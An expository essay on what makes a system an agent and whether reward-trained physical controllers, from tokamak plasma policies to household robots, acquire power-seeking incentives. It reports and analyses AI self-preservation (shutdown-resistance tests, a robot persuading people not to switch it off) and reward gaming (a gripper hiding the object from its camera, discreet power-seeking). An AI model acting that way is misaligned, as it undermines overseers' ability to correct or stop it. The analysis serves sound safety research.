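*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, the observer relies on the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

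For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He excludes the lectern in his lecture room, because assuming that it wants to stay where it is predicts only that it will stay there, which everybody already knew. A chess computer is different, because assuming that it wants to win narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

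A thermostat barely qualifies as an agent. Its states have little to do with temperature, since the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to other equipment. The best controller for the one-line system is similar, because its rule, u = −0.79x, works whether x is in centimetres or degrees. Dennett thinks richer systems differ from thermostats in that they are hard to use anywhere else and adjust to changes in their surroundings so that they still work. The coil policy on TCV, with its 72 magnetic sensors and 19 coils, would be useless on almost any other machine, but that does not show that it would adjust to a change in its surroundings.

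### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn a similar idea into a calculation. They describe a system's behaviour in two ways. A device description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent description is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best available action towards it. If both kinds of description start with equal odds, then

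P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, averaged over many possible goals, and D is the same for many possible device rules.

The test used a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. Under the device rules, each move depended on the previous move and whatever was directly ahead.

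| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy path still counts as an agent's, because that balloon was hard to reach and simple reactive rules explained the path badly.

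Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" because the mechanical description, "heat when it's cold", and the agent description, "keep the room near 19 degrees", are about equally simple. They also discuss the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. Describing this network mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, while the agent description, "it wants to win", is short. The coil policy is also a large network with a simple objective, so the same reasoning favours describing it as an agent.

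### Changing what the actions do

Both of these tests judge a system by what it does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that such tests can attribute a goal to a system that serves it only by accident. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

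The main example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side. The mouse ends up on the side it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so the mouse gets it 70 per cent of the time by choosing right and 30 per cent by choosing left. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left.

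To test for agency, an experimenter changes what a system's actions do, gives the system a chance to learn about the change, and checks whether its policy changes. The experimenter then removes the actions' effects altogether. If the policy still responds to the change, the response had some other cause and is not evidence of a goal.

Kenton and colleagues apply this to a thermostat whose heater somebody has replaced with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

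### Reversed magnets

The same test gives a clear answer for a plasma policy. Suppose that somebody reconnects a tokamak's coils the wrong way round, so that every command pushes the plasma in the opposite direction. In the one-line system, the sign of the command changes:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − u(t) + w(t)

A frozen policy that sends −0.79x now multiplies the deviation by 1.2 + 0.79 = 1.99 at every step. After ten steps the deviation is almost a thousand times larger, compared with about six times larger without any control. The loop remains closed because the policy receives every new measurement and responds to it, although always in the wrong direction.

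If the coils had been reversed in the simulator before training, the same training process would have produced a policy that sends +0.79x, with the same cost of 1.95 per step. The consequences of commands can change the policy only during training, so the training process is what adapts. Kenton and colleagues therefore count reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

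Engineers can guess what a policy will do after retraining on a changed machine by asking what would earn the most reward there. This doesn't work for a policy that is already frozen, because it will keep responding as it was trained to, even if its commands now ruin the objective. Dennett's strategy of treating a system as a rational agent fails here too, since a rational agent that wanted a centred plasma would reverse its commands.

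A frozen policy can still adapt within a run if it has the right kind of memory. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) describes a controller that keeps a list of possible systems, gives each a weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as results come in. It treats its own past commands as interventions, so it learns how the coils are wired from what happens after a command, not from the fact that it issued the command.

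Suppose such a controller starts with a 99 per cent probability that the coils are normal. The deviation is 2, so the controller sends −1.58. Without disturbances, the next deviation should be 0.82 if the coils are normal and 3.98 if they are reversed. A result of 3.98 is about 150 times as likely with reversed coils, so observing it raises the probability of a reversal from 1 to about 60 per cent. If the controller then acts on the more likely possibility and sends +0.79x, the deviation falls to 1.6 and then 0.7. Under the memoryless policy, it would have grown to 7.9 and then 15.8.

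A network can learn to do something like this during training and then do it with frozen parameters, because the weights that change are part of its memory. But it would probably have to train on both normal and reversed coils. The wrong kind of memory makes things worse. For example, if the coils were reversed, the policy that Xing and colleagues gave a running sum of past errors would push harder in the wrong direction as the sum grew.

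Whether the network with memory is itself an agent depends on what counts as its policy. The rule that maps a whole history of measurements to a command never changes, but the rule that maps the present measurement to a command changes within a step or two. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method's answer can depend on which variables the analyst includes and how finely the analyst divides them. Treating the second rule as the policy is more useful for safety because it captures the network's ability to recover from a change its operators did not tell it about.

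### Seven cases

Dennett, Orseau et al., and Kenton et al. all discuss thermostats, and Kenton et al. also discuss frozen policies. The other verdicts below come from applying their definitions.

| System | Does assuming a goal help to predict it? (Dennett) | Better description (Orseau and colleagues) | Adapts in use if its outputs have different effects? (Kenton and colleagues) | Adapts if the process that made it is included? |
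|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | Only the goal of accuracy | Unclear | No | Only to a change in scoring |
| Thermostat | Barely | Tie | No | Yes, through its designers |
| Hand-tuned feedback controller | A little | Close to a tie | No | Yes, through the engineer who tunes it |
| Frozen reward-trained plasma policy | Yes, on a familiar machine | Agent | No, unless it has a suitable memory | Yes, through reward training |
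| Imitation-trained robot | Yes, in familiar situations | Agent | No | Only through new demonstrations |
| Planner with a learned model | Yes, while its model is right | Agent | Only if its model changes | Yes |
| Robot that keeps learning in use | Yes | Agent | Yes, given time | Yes |

The imitation-trained robot and the plasma policy differ only in the last column. If somebody reversed the robot's motors, retraining it on the old recordings would produce the same policy, because those recordings show the commands that used to work. New recordings would fix the problem, but the adaptation would come from the demonstrators, who would soon learn to move the controls the other way.

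A planner whose model has the wrong sign fails as the frozen policy does. Measuring and planning again will not help, because every new plan uses the same faulty model. But an engineer can correct the sign in the model, and the next command will be right. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell a person that their actions now have different effects. An engineer can do something similar for a planner, but has to retrain or rewrite a memoryless policy.

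A robot that is still training, for example with RL Token, would eventually adapt to reversed motors without anyone's help. This might take a long time, because RL Token penalises movements that differ from the frozen clone's, and the clone would keep outputting the wrong ones.

The weather model is hard to classify under all three tests. We can predict its forecasts to some extent by assuming that it aims to be accurate, but also by knowing what its makers designed it for. Taken literally, Kenton and colleagues' definition even counts the model together with its training as an agent, because a different scoring rule would have produced different forecasts. They also classify the critic in actor-critic training, which only estimates rewards, as an agent whose goal is accurate estimates. The label "agent" therefore doesn't separate predictors from controllers.

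The actor-critic example also shows how an analysis of a plasma policy could go wrong. If an analyst treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment, no chain of arrows in the diagram runs from the critic's estimates through the outside world to its goal, which is to be accurate. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world. A coarser diagram that treats the actor and critic as a single agent gives the right answer.

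### Feedback as purpose

In an older tradition, feedback is enough for goal-directed behaviour, and reversed magnets would not matter. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding text of cybernetics, identifies goal-directed behaviour with behaviour under negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from a goal corrects the output. A torpedo that homes in on its target qualifies, but a clock does not, because its movement has no final state to reach. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay came out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

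By the cyberneticists' standard, the frozen coil policy already pursues a goal, and so does the tearing-mode network once it is connected to the heaters. This standard captures something important that a test requiring adaptation misses, because a homing torpedo is dangerous to a ship even if it could not cope with a reversed rudder.

The cybernetic definition is far too broad. A thermostat connected to a boiler satisfies it as well as a torpedo does, so goal-directedness in this sense is a very poor guide to how dangerous a system is. The torpedo is dangerous because it carries explosives and somebody has set it to chase ships.

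Later versions of the definition cover even more systems. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, discusses a marble in a bowl, which returns to the bottom after any small push in any direction. Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the marble because they required a system to supply the energy for its own behaviour. Philosophers who dropped that condition looked for others, such as requiring at least two independent forces to restore the goal state, but a pendulum with a steel bob hanging above a magnet meets that condition too. Bedau quotes the philosopher Ernest Nagel's worry that if nearly every process that settles into equilibrium is goal-directed, the term no longer distinguishes anything.

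A better criterion for agency may be the variety of ways a system reaches its goal. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, points out that an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and doubts that physiology alone would reveal what these behaviors have in common. The goal explains why they belong together. Describing a thermostat's single mechanism, by contrast, explains everything it does.

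Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked goal-directed behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires two forecasts, one of the target's path and one of the stone's.

### Where the control is

Systems that predict also differ in how closely prediction is tied to action. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) compares brains with agents built on language models. In a brain, prediction evolved to improve control, the two share circuits, and the results of each action recalibrate both. Developers of language-model agents start with a network that predicts text, then surround it with ordinary software that carries out its actions, stores its memory and determines when it stops. The paper calls the boundary between the network and this software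 the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division of mind and body.

The paper is about language models, but its description also fits the tearing-mode controller on DIII-D well, because that controller's goal and limits are in code outside the network. The coil policy on TCV is much less divided into separate parts, because one network does everything between the sensors and the voltages.

The coil policy therefore resembles a brain in its structure but not in how it learns. A brain keeps learning from the effects of its actions, while the coil policy stopped learning when the researchers froze it. The cut doesn't depend on how developers trained the network, either. According to the paper, a network trained by reinforcement learning can also have its memory, permissions and stopping rules in outside software.

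The position of the cut does determine what someone must change to give the system a different goal. On DIII-D, a physicist can rewrite a few lines of the threshold rule. On TCV, engineers can supply different target values, but any goal that the targets cannot express requires a new reward and retraining. According to the paper, this second situation will probably become more common in language-model agents, because training on the results of actions moves decisions from the outside software into the network.

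### Degrees of agency

None of these tests gives a dividing line that is both sharp and useful. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) instead propose a profile that rates a system separately on seven capacities, including having goals, planning, learning from unexpected results and working without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities, while a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room has several, each to a small extent. Chai and Railton add that people don't usually describe pure predictors, such as the protein model AlphaFold, as agents.

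*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) ranks controllers by how much they can change about themselves while running. Its five levels range from a fixed control law to a system that designs its own control structure and objectives. Most of the fusion controllers described so far would be at the bottom. The DIII-D controller in which one network chooses among three others is a little higher, because it selects its own control strategy.

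The seven cases differ mainly in four ways: how well a system adapts when its actions have new effects, how long its horizon is, how broad a range of goals it can pursue, and how good its model of the world is. These vary independently. WeatherNext 3 has a far more detailed model of its subject than any of the controllers, but it does not adapt in use and does not try to bring about any particular weather. The planner built on V-JEPA 2 accepts a photograph of almost any arrangement of objects as its goal, but it plans only one movement ahead. The coil policy also has a short effective horizon, of 10 milliseconds. A robot practising with RL Token adapts within hours, but only to a few seconds of one task.

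A system that was high on all four dimensions would be much harder to contain than any of these. Even in situations nobody had prepared it for, it could detect that its usual actions had stopped working, find others, and accept immediate losses for long-term results. Whether it would also seek power would depend on its incentives.

Closing a control loop changes a system only slightly on these dimensions. When the DIII-D team connected the tearing-mode network to the heaters, the combined system gained one narrow goal, but no better model of the plasma and no new ability to adapt.

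## Whether physical control creates instrumental incentives

A system that adapts quickly and plans far ahead still needs a reason to gain influence beyond its task. The argument that physical control supplies one has four premises:

1. Reward training selects policies for their effects on the world.
2. Under many different rewards, the same intermediate conditions help, such as more actuator capacity, continued operation and favourable sensor readings.
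3. The controller can bring these conditions about with its actuators, and the benefit arrives within its horizon.
4. Training finds policies that do this.

If all four hold, reward-trained controllers tend to seek such conditions. Predictors do not, because they fail the first premise.

That first premise is about how a system is trained, not what hardware it controls. The tearing-mode network on DIII-D doesn't satisfy it, even when its output moves the heaters, and neither does a robot that only copies demonstrations. A forecaster without actuators can satisfy it, for instance if a grid operator publishes load forecasts from two models and keeps the model that proves more accurate. Bengio and colleagues largely accept the rest of the argument. They cite theoretical work suggesting that almost any goal-directed optimisation produces subgoals such as self-preservation and power-seeking, so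 they exclude that kind of optimisation from their predictor's training.

The critics mostly dispute the second premise. Everitt and colleagues' diagram test cannot settle whether that premise is true, because the test checks one reward at a time and the premise is about what many rewards have in common.

### The power-seeking theorem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea that some means are useful for almost any end, which he called instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of it for reinforcement learning. Its setting has a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and the agent's action in one state determines the probability of each possible next state.

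They define the power of a state s as the average reward an agent could attain from there, over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward in s itself, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot change. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

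Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A permanently switched-off robot stays in one state and gets that state's reward, which averages 0.5, so its power is 0.5. A robot that can settle in either of two states gets the higher of their two rewards, which averages 0.67. With nine states to choose from, its power is 0.9.

These averages depend on how the rewards are distributed. To avoid this dependence, Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards, assign it to the states in every possible order, and count how many orders favour each action. Suppose a robot can either let somebody switch it off, or stay on and then settle in state A or state B, and the three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being off is best in two of the six orders, and staying on is best in the other four. If there were ten states to settle in, staying on would be best in ten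 elevenths of the orders.

The proof works by swapping the rewards of "off" and A. Whenever being off is best, the swap gives an order in which staying on is best, so the orders that favour being off can never be a majority.

The general theorem needs the same symmetry. After a relabelling that swaps states in pairs, the options that follow one action must include a copy of all the options that follow the other, and the agent must have no other way to reach those states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to satisfy. A second result has a weaker requirement. If an agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, only the states where it ends up matter, so only those need to match. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others reachable. Most ways of assigning rewards to those states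 therefore make it best to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

The result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with power 0.75 and another leads to a state with power 0.67. The first action is optimal for only a third of random rewards because it is usually a detour.

They also note that the theorem covers only optimal policies that can observe the whole state, while learned policies are rarely optimal and most real tasks are only partly observable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They add that the count weights all orders equally, although designers usually try to choose a good reward.

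### Having power and pursuing it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates the claim that power would be valuable to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue, which Bostrom conflates. A billion dollars would help Gallow with his goals, but he is unlikely to try to get it because trying would take time and might fail. Similarly, an agent that wants only to bring somebody milk as fast as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources.

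Gallow then asks what a rational agent with random desires would do. For a single choice between two options, he proves that such desires are equally likely to favour either one, whatever the options are. He does find three biases in more complicated choices:

- Among three or more options, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The expected value of an uncertain option is an average over its possible outcomes, and averages are rarely extreme. In one of his examples, the three options have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
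- The agent tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can keep them and then choose between two outcomes, or change them and get a third. If the values of all three are independent draws from the same distribution, it does best by changing its desires only a third of the time.
- The agent tends to keep later choices open. If it can take the first of ten prizes or wait for one of the other nine, the first is its favourite only one time in ten.

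A bias towards keeping choices open can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Most of its possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. The biases can also conflict. In a forum reply, Gallow explains that more plans involve power, which makes choosing one of them more likely, but that these plans leave more to chance, which makes it less likely. He does not know which bias would be stronger.

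Thorstad adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that agents have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice one for another. He could use stolen money, for example, but does not rob banks. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, a much stronger claim than that power is useful. He makes three objections to the theorem.

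His first objection is that it supports the wrong premise. It suggests that agents will avoid being shut down, which would make a hostile system harder to stop, but it gives no reason to expect hostility. An agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek power as Turner and colleagues define it.

He then describes Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. If engineers replaced the single "off" state with Dreamland, then by the same count most rewards would favour going there. Either this is an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland much like being off, in which case counting options was a poor guide. By this count, a disabled robot that could still choose among a thousand patterns of indicator lights would have more power than a working robot with a hundred useful actions.

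Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he could not easily have ended up with those values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more orderings that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He counts a position as more powerful if it lets the agent bring about every set of probabilities over outcomes that it could before, and some new ones as well. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose such a position. For example, if the new possibilities help with 20 per cent of goals and make no difference to the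 rest, an agent that breaks ties at random chooses the more powerful position 60 per cent of the time. If the range of possibilities expands in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful position and will even accept a small risk to get it.

Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely have this form, because most open some possibilities and close others. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the rest at 1/6.

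| Agent's goals | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | Chance if it can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good, one is bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is good, three are bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first position, while one that is hard to please prefers the second. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal, and that it may predict little where many parties keep each other in check. He also notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. For example, if a group of friends would all accept any pizza topping that any of them suggested, each has complete power over the order.

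In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. For a reward-trained controller, promoting a goal can readily be taken to mean raising the expected total reward.

### When engineers know the reward

Most of this debate concerns agents whose goals are unknown. But engineers wrote the plasma controllers' rewards, so they can check which conditions those rewards favour. Thorstad's objection to shuffled values therefore applies fully here, since no likely mistake would swap the reward for a well-shaped plasma with the reward for a plasma touching the wall.

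Continued operation does not always help, but the EAST start-up policy has an incentive to keep operating because it loses future reward whenever an episode ends early. In the simulator, the way to keep operating is to keep the plasma from crossing the limits that would end the episode.

The robots that learned to fold laundry had the opposite kind of reward, −1 for every step and a large penalty for failure. Suppose that a fold takes 500 steps and that somebody switches the robot off after 50. The incentive depends on how engineers score the interrupted attempt:

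| How engineers score the interruption | Score if switched off | Score if it finishes | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an ending without a penalty | −50 | −500 | Being switched off |
| As a failure, with a penalty of 1,000 | −1,050 | −500 | Staying on |
| They discard the attempt | None | −500 | Neither, directly |

So a single line in the training code can create an incentive to stay on, remove it or reverse it.

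The second premise is more plausible for a robot that does many jobs, and in that case it does not depend on random rewards. Tidying, cooking and carrying are all easier with a charged battery, a working arm and a clear view. If engineers train one policy on all of these jobs, each job reinforces the same preparations.

### A controller that could raise its own limit

Premise three can fail even when a condition would clearly help. In the one-line system from earlier, the deviation grows by a fifth at every step. Suppose that commands must lie between -1 and 1. At a deviation of 5, the growth is 1, which the largest command can just cancel. Without disturbances, a deviation of 6 grows to 6.2, then 6.44, and about 11 after ten steps, even if the controller applies the largest opposing command every time.

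If the limit were 2, the controller could correct deviations of up to 10. Starting from 6, the largest commands would reduce the deviation step by step to 5.2, 4.2, 3.1, 1.7 and nearly zero. Raising the limit increases the controller's power in Tarsney's sense, because the controller could still send every command it could send before.

Even with the lower limit, many goals share an intermediate condition. Whether a controller has to hold the deviation at 0, 3 or −4, it must avoid passing 5, because it can't bring the deviation back from there. This is a modest physical version of keeping options open, and engineers want controllers to do it.

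Gallow's question about pursuit, applied here, is whether the controller would accept a penalty to raise its limit. Suppose raising it adds a one-time penalty of 3 and reduces the penalty by 0.1 at every step from now on. The total discounted reduction is 0.1/(1 − γ), which exceeds 3 only if γ is above about 0.967.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Discounted saving | Saving minus cost |
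|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1 | −2 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 2 | −1 |
| 0.967 | 30 steps | 3 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 10 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 100 | 97 |

The policies for TCV and EAST were trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so the higher limit would add more discounted reward than a policy would give up to get it. A short horizon does not rule out an incentive to gain capacity if the gain is immediate and requires giving up little reward.

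Discounting does rule out slow methods. With a discount factor of 0.99, the higher limit stops being worthwhile if the benefit starts 120 steps late, which is 0.12 seconds on EAST and 12 milliseconds on TCV. Getting a person to fit a larger power supply would take far longer. On EAST, a reward a minute away has a weight of about 10^−262, and episodes last only 1.2 seconds.

The more dependable protection is to give the policy no command that raises the limit. Adishchev and colleagues cap the current in each main coil at 12.5 kA, and the policy's ten outputs can change only the gas supply and the currents below that cap. A higher cap might improve the score, which would be an incentive to raise it, but the policy has no way to do so. At DIII-D, the policy that ran into the operators' lower limit on beam power couldn't change that limit either.

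TCV's controller could not have raised its reward by producing misleading sensor readings, because the simulator computed the reward from the state of the simulated plasma. When the reward depends on a camera's images, as in the experiments where a gripper hid the object, the controller can raise its reward by changing what the camera records.

### What training can find

A policy trained in a simulator can learn to use only the effects that the simulator models. Suppose that on the real machine a certain rapid sequence of voltages would disable a protective relay that shuts down the coils. If the simulator has no relay, the sequence can change the policy's score only by affecting the simulated plasma, so training cannot favour the sequence for disabling the relay. The policy might still send it by accident, which could be serious, but training would not have taught the policy to send it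 when a shutdown was near.

Turner and colleagues make the related point in an appendix that an agent gains no usable power from opportunities it does not know about. In their example, an agent chooses between two rooms. The left room leads to two possible final states, both easy to find. The right room leads to three, but two of them can each be reached only by one exact action, out of more actions than anyone could ever try. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the right room gives an ideal agent more power (0.75) than the left room (0.67). An agent that has explored for a realistic time knows only one final state on the right, so the right room is worth 0.5 to it and it does better on the left.

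Practice on real hardware removes the simulator's protection, so the only remaining safeguard is the difficulty of finding an opportunity by trial and error. In several hundred attempts, the robots that practised inserting connectors and screws could find a better way to press on a plug, but they were very unlikely to find a long sequence of movements that stopped someone from switching them off.

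A general robot driven by a language model need not discover it by chance. The model has learned from text that machines have off switches, that batteries run down and that people can be talked out of things. The model could combine these facts into a plan that was not in the robot's training, just as it can follow an instruction to fetch an object the robot has never handled. For such a robot, the fourth premise does not depend on what a simulator includes or how long the robot practises.

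A system can know how to stay switched on without trying to. Bengio and colleagues suggest that language models could acquire the motive both from learning to imitate people, who want to survive, and from later training that rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that the behaviour is difficult to correct, because training that punishes power-seeking when somebody notices it may still reward discreet power-seeking, which leads to results that earn reward.

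Thorstad is less worried, because language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the fear that an advanced system would take a badly worded goal literally because it didn't understand what people meant. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do during hours of unsupervised work after training that rewarded shortcuts, since GPT-4o was only answering a question about an outrageous plan.

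Direct evidence on whether AI systems resist shutdown comes from language models working on computers, not from robots. Bengio and colleagues cite tests by Schlatter and others in which AI systems resisted shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) counters that Grok 4, one of the thirteen models tested, accounted for most of the resistance, and that most of the other results are evidence against widespread resistance. A robot built on such a model might therefore resist shutdown, but the tests don't justify confidently expecting it to.

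### Three controllers

The argument's strength depends mainly on a controller's horizon, what it can reach and what it knows. The factory robot below is trained with a reward on a single insertion task, much like the robots that learned to plug in cables. The household robot, which is hypothetical, takes spoken instructions, plans with a language model and receives some reward training on long tasks.

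| | Plasma controller (EAST, simulated) | Factory robot | General household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 0.1 seconds | Seconds | Hours, perhaps longer |
| Reach | Coil currents and gas | The part, the fixture and the camera's view | Doors, plugs, switches, other devices and, through speech, people |
| Knowledge | 109 measurements and targets | Demonstrations, camera images and several hundred attempts | Text and images from the web, plus its own experience |
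| Selected for its effects? | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Do shared conditions help? | Yes, within the plasma | Yes, within the task | Yes, across many tasks |
| Can it bring them about in time? | Only within the plasma | A few of them | Many of them |
| Would training find the way? | Only what the simulator contains | Simple tricks | Possibly, without any search |

For the plasma controller, the argument succeeds only in a narrow sense. The policy steers toward intermediate conditions, such as a plasma it can still recover and, on EAST, an early change of shape that leads to higher rewards. The engineers anticipated some of this and set limits. For instance, Adishchev and colleagues end an episode if the currents in the central magnet's coils drift too far apart, because the policy could otherwise use those coils to shape the plasma. Nothing outside the machine satisfies the third premise, let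 alone the fourth.

The factory robot is an intermediate case. If its reward comes from a camera, a few hundred attempts may be enough for it to learn to block that camera with its arm. It would gain from continued operation only if engineers scored interruptions as failures, and even then it would have to find a movement that prevented them. A fence around the robot and a stop button outside the fence make that harder. Its likely faults are therefore false successes and worn sockets, which can be costly or dangerous to somebody nearby but give the robot no lasting influence.

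The household robot could satisfy all four premises. The first is uncertain because most robot models still learn mainly from demonstrations, though reward training on long tasks would make it hold more fully. The second is easy to meet because so many chores need the same resources. The third holds because a robot that can unplug a vacuum cleaner can probably also plug itself in. The fourth is also uncertain. The general knowledge that would let the robot work out how to stay on would also let it understand that its owners want to be able to turn it off, and which of these it acts on depends on its training. Moving the off switch out of the robot's reach would remove one way of staying on, but the robot could still try to persuade people not to press it.

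## Keeping prediction and control apart in practice

People could avoid most of these incentives by using AI systems only for predictions and advice, and taking every action themselves. The main objection is that the arrangement will not last, because people will keep finding good reasons to let the systems act.

### Tools, oracles and agents

The writer Gwern makes this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that responds to two older proposals. One is the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bostrom pointed out that an oracle is easy to confine and that people can sometimes check its answers with little effort. But he warned that it might lead its users to ask easier questions, or might itself make the world more predictable.

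The other proposal is the "tool AI", which Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed in 2011. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky says a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows it to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. In most existing software, programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, so he expected even very advanced AI to work as a tool.

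Gwern's first argument against this is economic. A person who reviews every output limits how fast the process can run. If review takes half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast computer can at most double the rate. Reviewers also add their own mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked from the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human errors increasingly decided games.

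The second argument is that systems learn better when they can act. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so in principle it can match any tool. Gwern's examples of useful actions include choosing which part of an image to process, how long to compute and which examples to train on. But a weather model could do all of these without influencing the weather. The argument supports physical action only where a system needs data that only experiments can provide.

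Controlling a machine is such a case. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, describe a planner that ran the fans and water valves on one of Google's server floors. They compared three versions of its predictor, running each for about a day:

| Training data for the predictor | Average cost of power and water |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random commands within safe limits | 110 |
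| A week of records from the existing controllers | 118 |
| 3 hours of commands that a planner judged best at the time | 140 |

The costs are on the researchers' own scale and cover only periods when temperature and pressure were close to their targets. The week of records contained 56 times as much data as the three hours of experiments but led to slightly worse control, again because the records were passive and the existing controllers had kept conditions very steady.

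Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents. Gwern also cites Eric Drexler, who argues that narrow tools will outcompete agents economically despite the benefits of agency.

### From advice to control at Google

Google's data centres are a well-documented case of the change from prediction to control. Google (2016) described neural networks it had trained with DeepMind on records from thousands of sensors. One group of networks forecast a site's power usage effectiveness, which is its total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Two more groups forecast temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that recommended actions would not break operating limits. Managers then decided whether to follow the recommendations, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*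 (2018).

In a live test, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40 per cent and the site's total overhead by 15 per cent. At a site with a ratio of 1.12, a 15 per cent cut would reduce the overhead from 0.12 to about 0.10. Google reports an average ratio of 1.09 across its sites for 2025.

By August 2018, the software was sending commands itself at several sites. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the operators suggested this. The operators had learned from the software's recommendations, for instance to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision.

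Every five minutes, the new system forecast the results of many combinations of actions and chose the one that used the least energy within the safety limits. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The system discarded actions whose results it could not forecast confidently. It checked the rest against the operators' limits, and each site's own control system checked them again. If the AI broke a limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the old hand-written rules at any time. Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller energy savings.

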